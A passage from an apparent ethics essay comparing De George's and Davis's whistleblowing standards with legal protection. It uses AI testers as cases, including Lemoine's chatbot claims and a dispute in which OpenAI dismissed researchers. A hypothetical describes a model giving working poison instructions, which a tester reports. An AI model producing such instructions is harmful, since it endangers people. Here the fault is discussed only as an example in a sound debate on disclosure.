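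Only a standard based on conscience clearly supports him, since he believed he was protecting someone. Jing discusses such views and notes that a man who denounced a woman to the church for witchcraft might also have been following his conscience. Jing takes this as a sign that there is no firm line between a whistleblower and an informer. The example also counts against the conscience standard, because the woman wasn't a witch, and sincerity doesn't protect the people a mistaken insider accuses.

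Suppose a tester reports that a model gives working instructions for a poison, and chemists later find that one step fails. Her report doesn't meet De George's condition about harm or Davis's requirement of truth, even though she did everything a careful person could have done. Under both theories, justification should depend on what she had reason to believe when she spoke. If insiders had to be right, sensible ones would wait for proof, which often comes only when an accident happens.

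*Google’s AI chatbot—sentient and similar to ‘a kid that happened to know* (Prater, 2022) reports that Lemoine also told reporters after his dismissal that the chatbot was racist and biased. He had been testing for that kind of fault, and outsiders could have checked the claim by talking to the chatbot. The claim probably got less attention than it deserved because he had first said the chatbot was sentient.

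### Why the law and ethics disagree

The careful tester with the failed poison would meet the legal test of reasonable belief. Lemoine would have trouble meeting it, because judges consider what a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have believed, as well as what the employee believed.

| | De George, permission | De George, duty | Davis, duty | Typical legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
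| Subject | Serious harm | Serious harm | Serious wrong that the insider's work supports | Usually a breach of law |
| Tell the company first? | Yes, up to the board | Yes, up to the board | No separate condition | Usually not |
| Must the insider be right? | Yes, read literally | Yes, read literally | Yes | No |
| Must disclosure be likely to work? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is the press an acceptable recipient? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

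The standards disagree mostly because they differ on what may be disclosed and to whom. An AI tester who tells a newspaper about a lethal but lawful fault, after the board has ignored her, satisfies De George's conditions for permission but may well have no legal protection. The 2016 immunity for trade secrets wouldn't help her either. An employee who reports a trivial accounting breach to the SEC to hurt a manager he dislikes may be fully protected, even though no serious harm was likely and he never gave the company a chance to correct the breach.

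Legal tests for disclosure differ from moral ones partly by design, because judges can apply a rule about breaches of law more easily than one about "considerable" harm. Protecting a report made out of spite also makes sense if the information is useful and the alternative is a trial about the insider's motives. But employees who treat the legal test as moral advice may conclude that they don't need to report a danger that breaks no law, or that they should go to an agency before telling a manager who would have fixed the fault promptly.

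Broader laws narrow the difference but don't remove it. The Department of Energy (2020) runs a scheme for contractors' staff at government-owned sites that covers practices they believe to be unsafe, illegal or wasteful. Its coverage of unsafe practices is close to De George's subject matter and doesn't depend on a broken rule. The employee in the 2020 appeal still lost because the department held that he hadn't made a protected disclosure.

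Neither kind of standard can settle a case when people disagree about what the insider did, as OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 still do.
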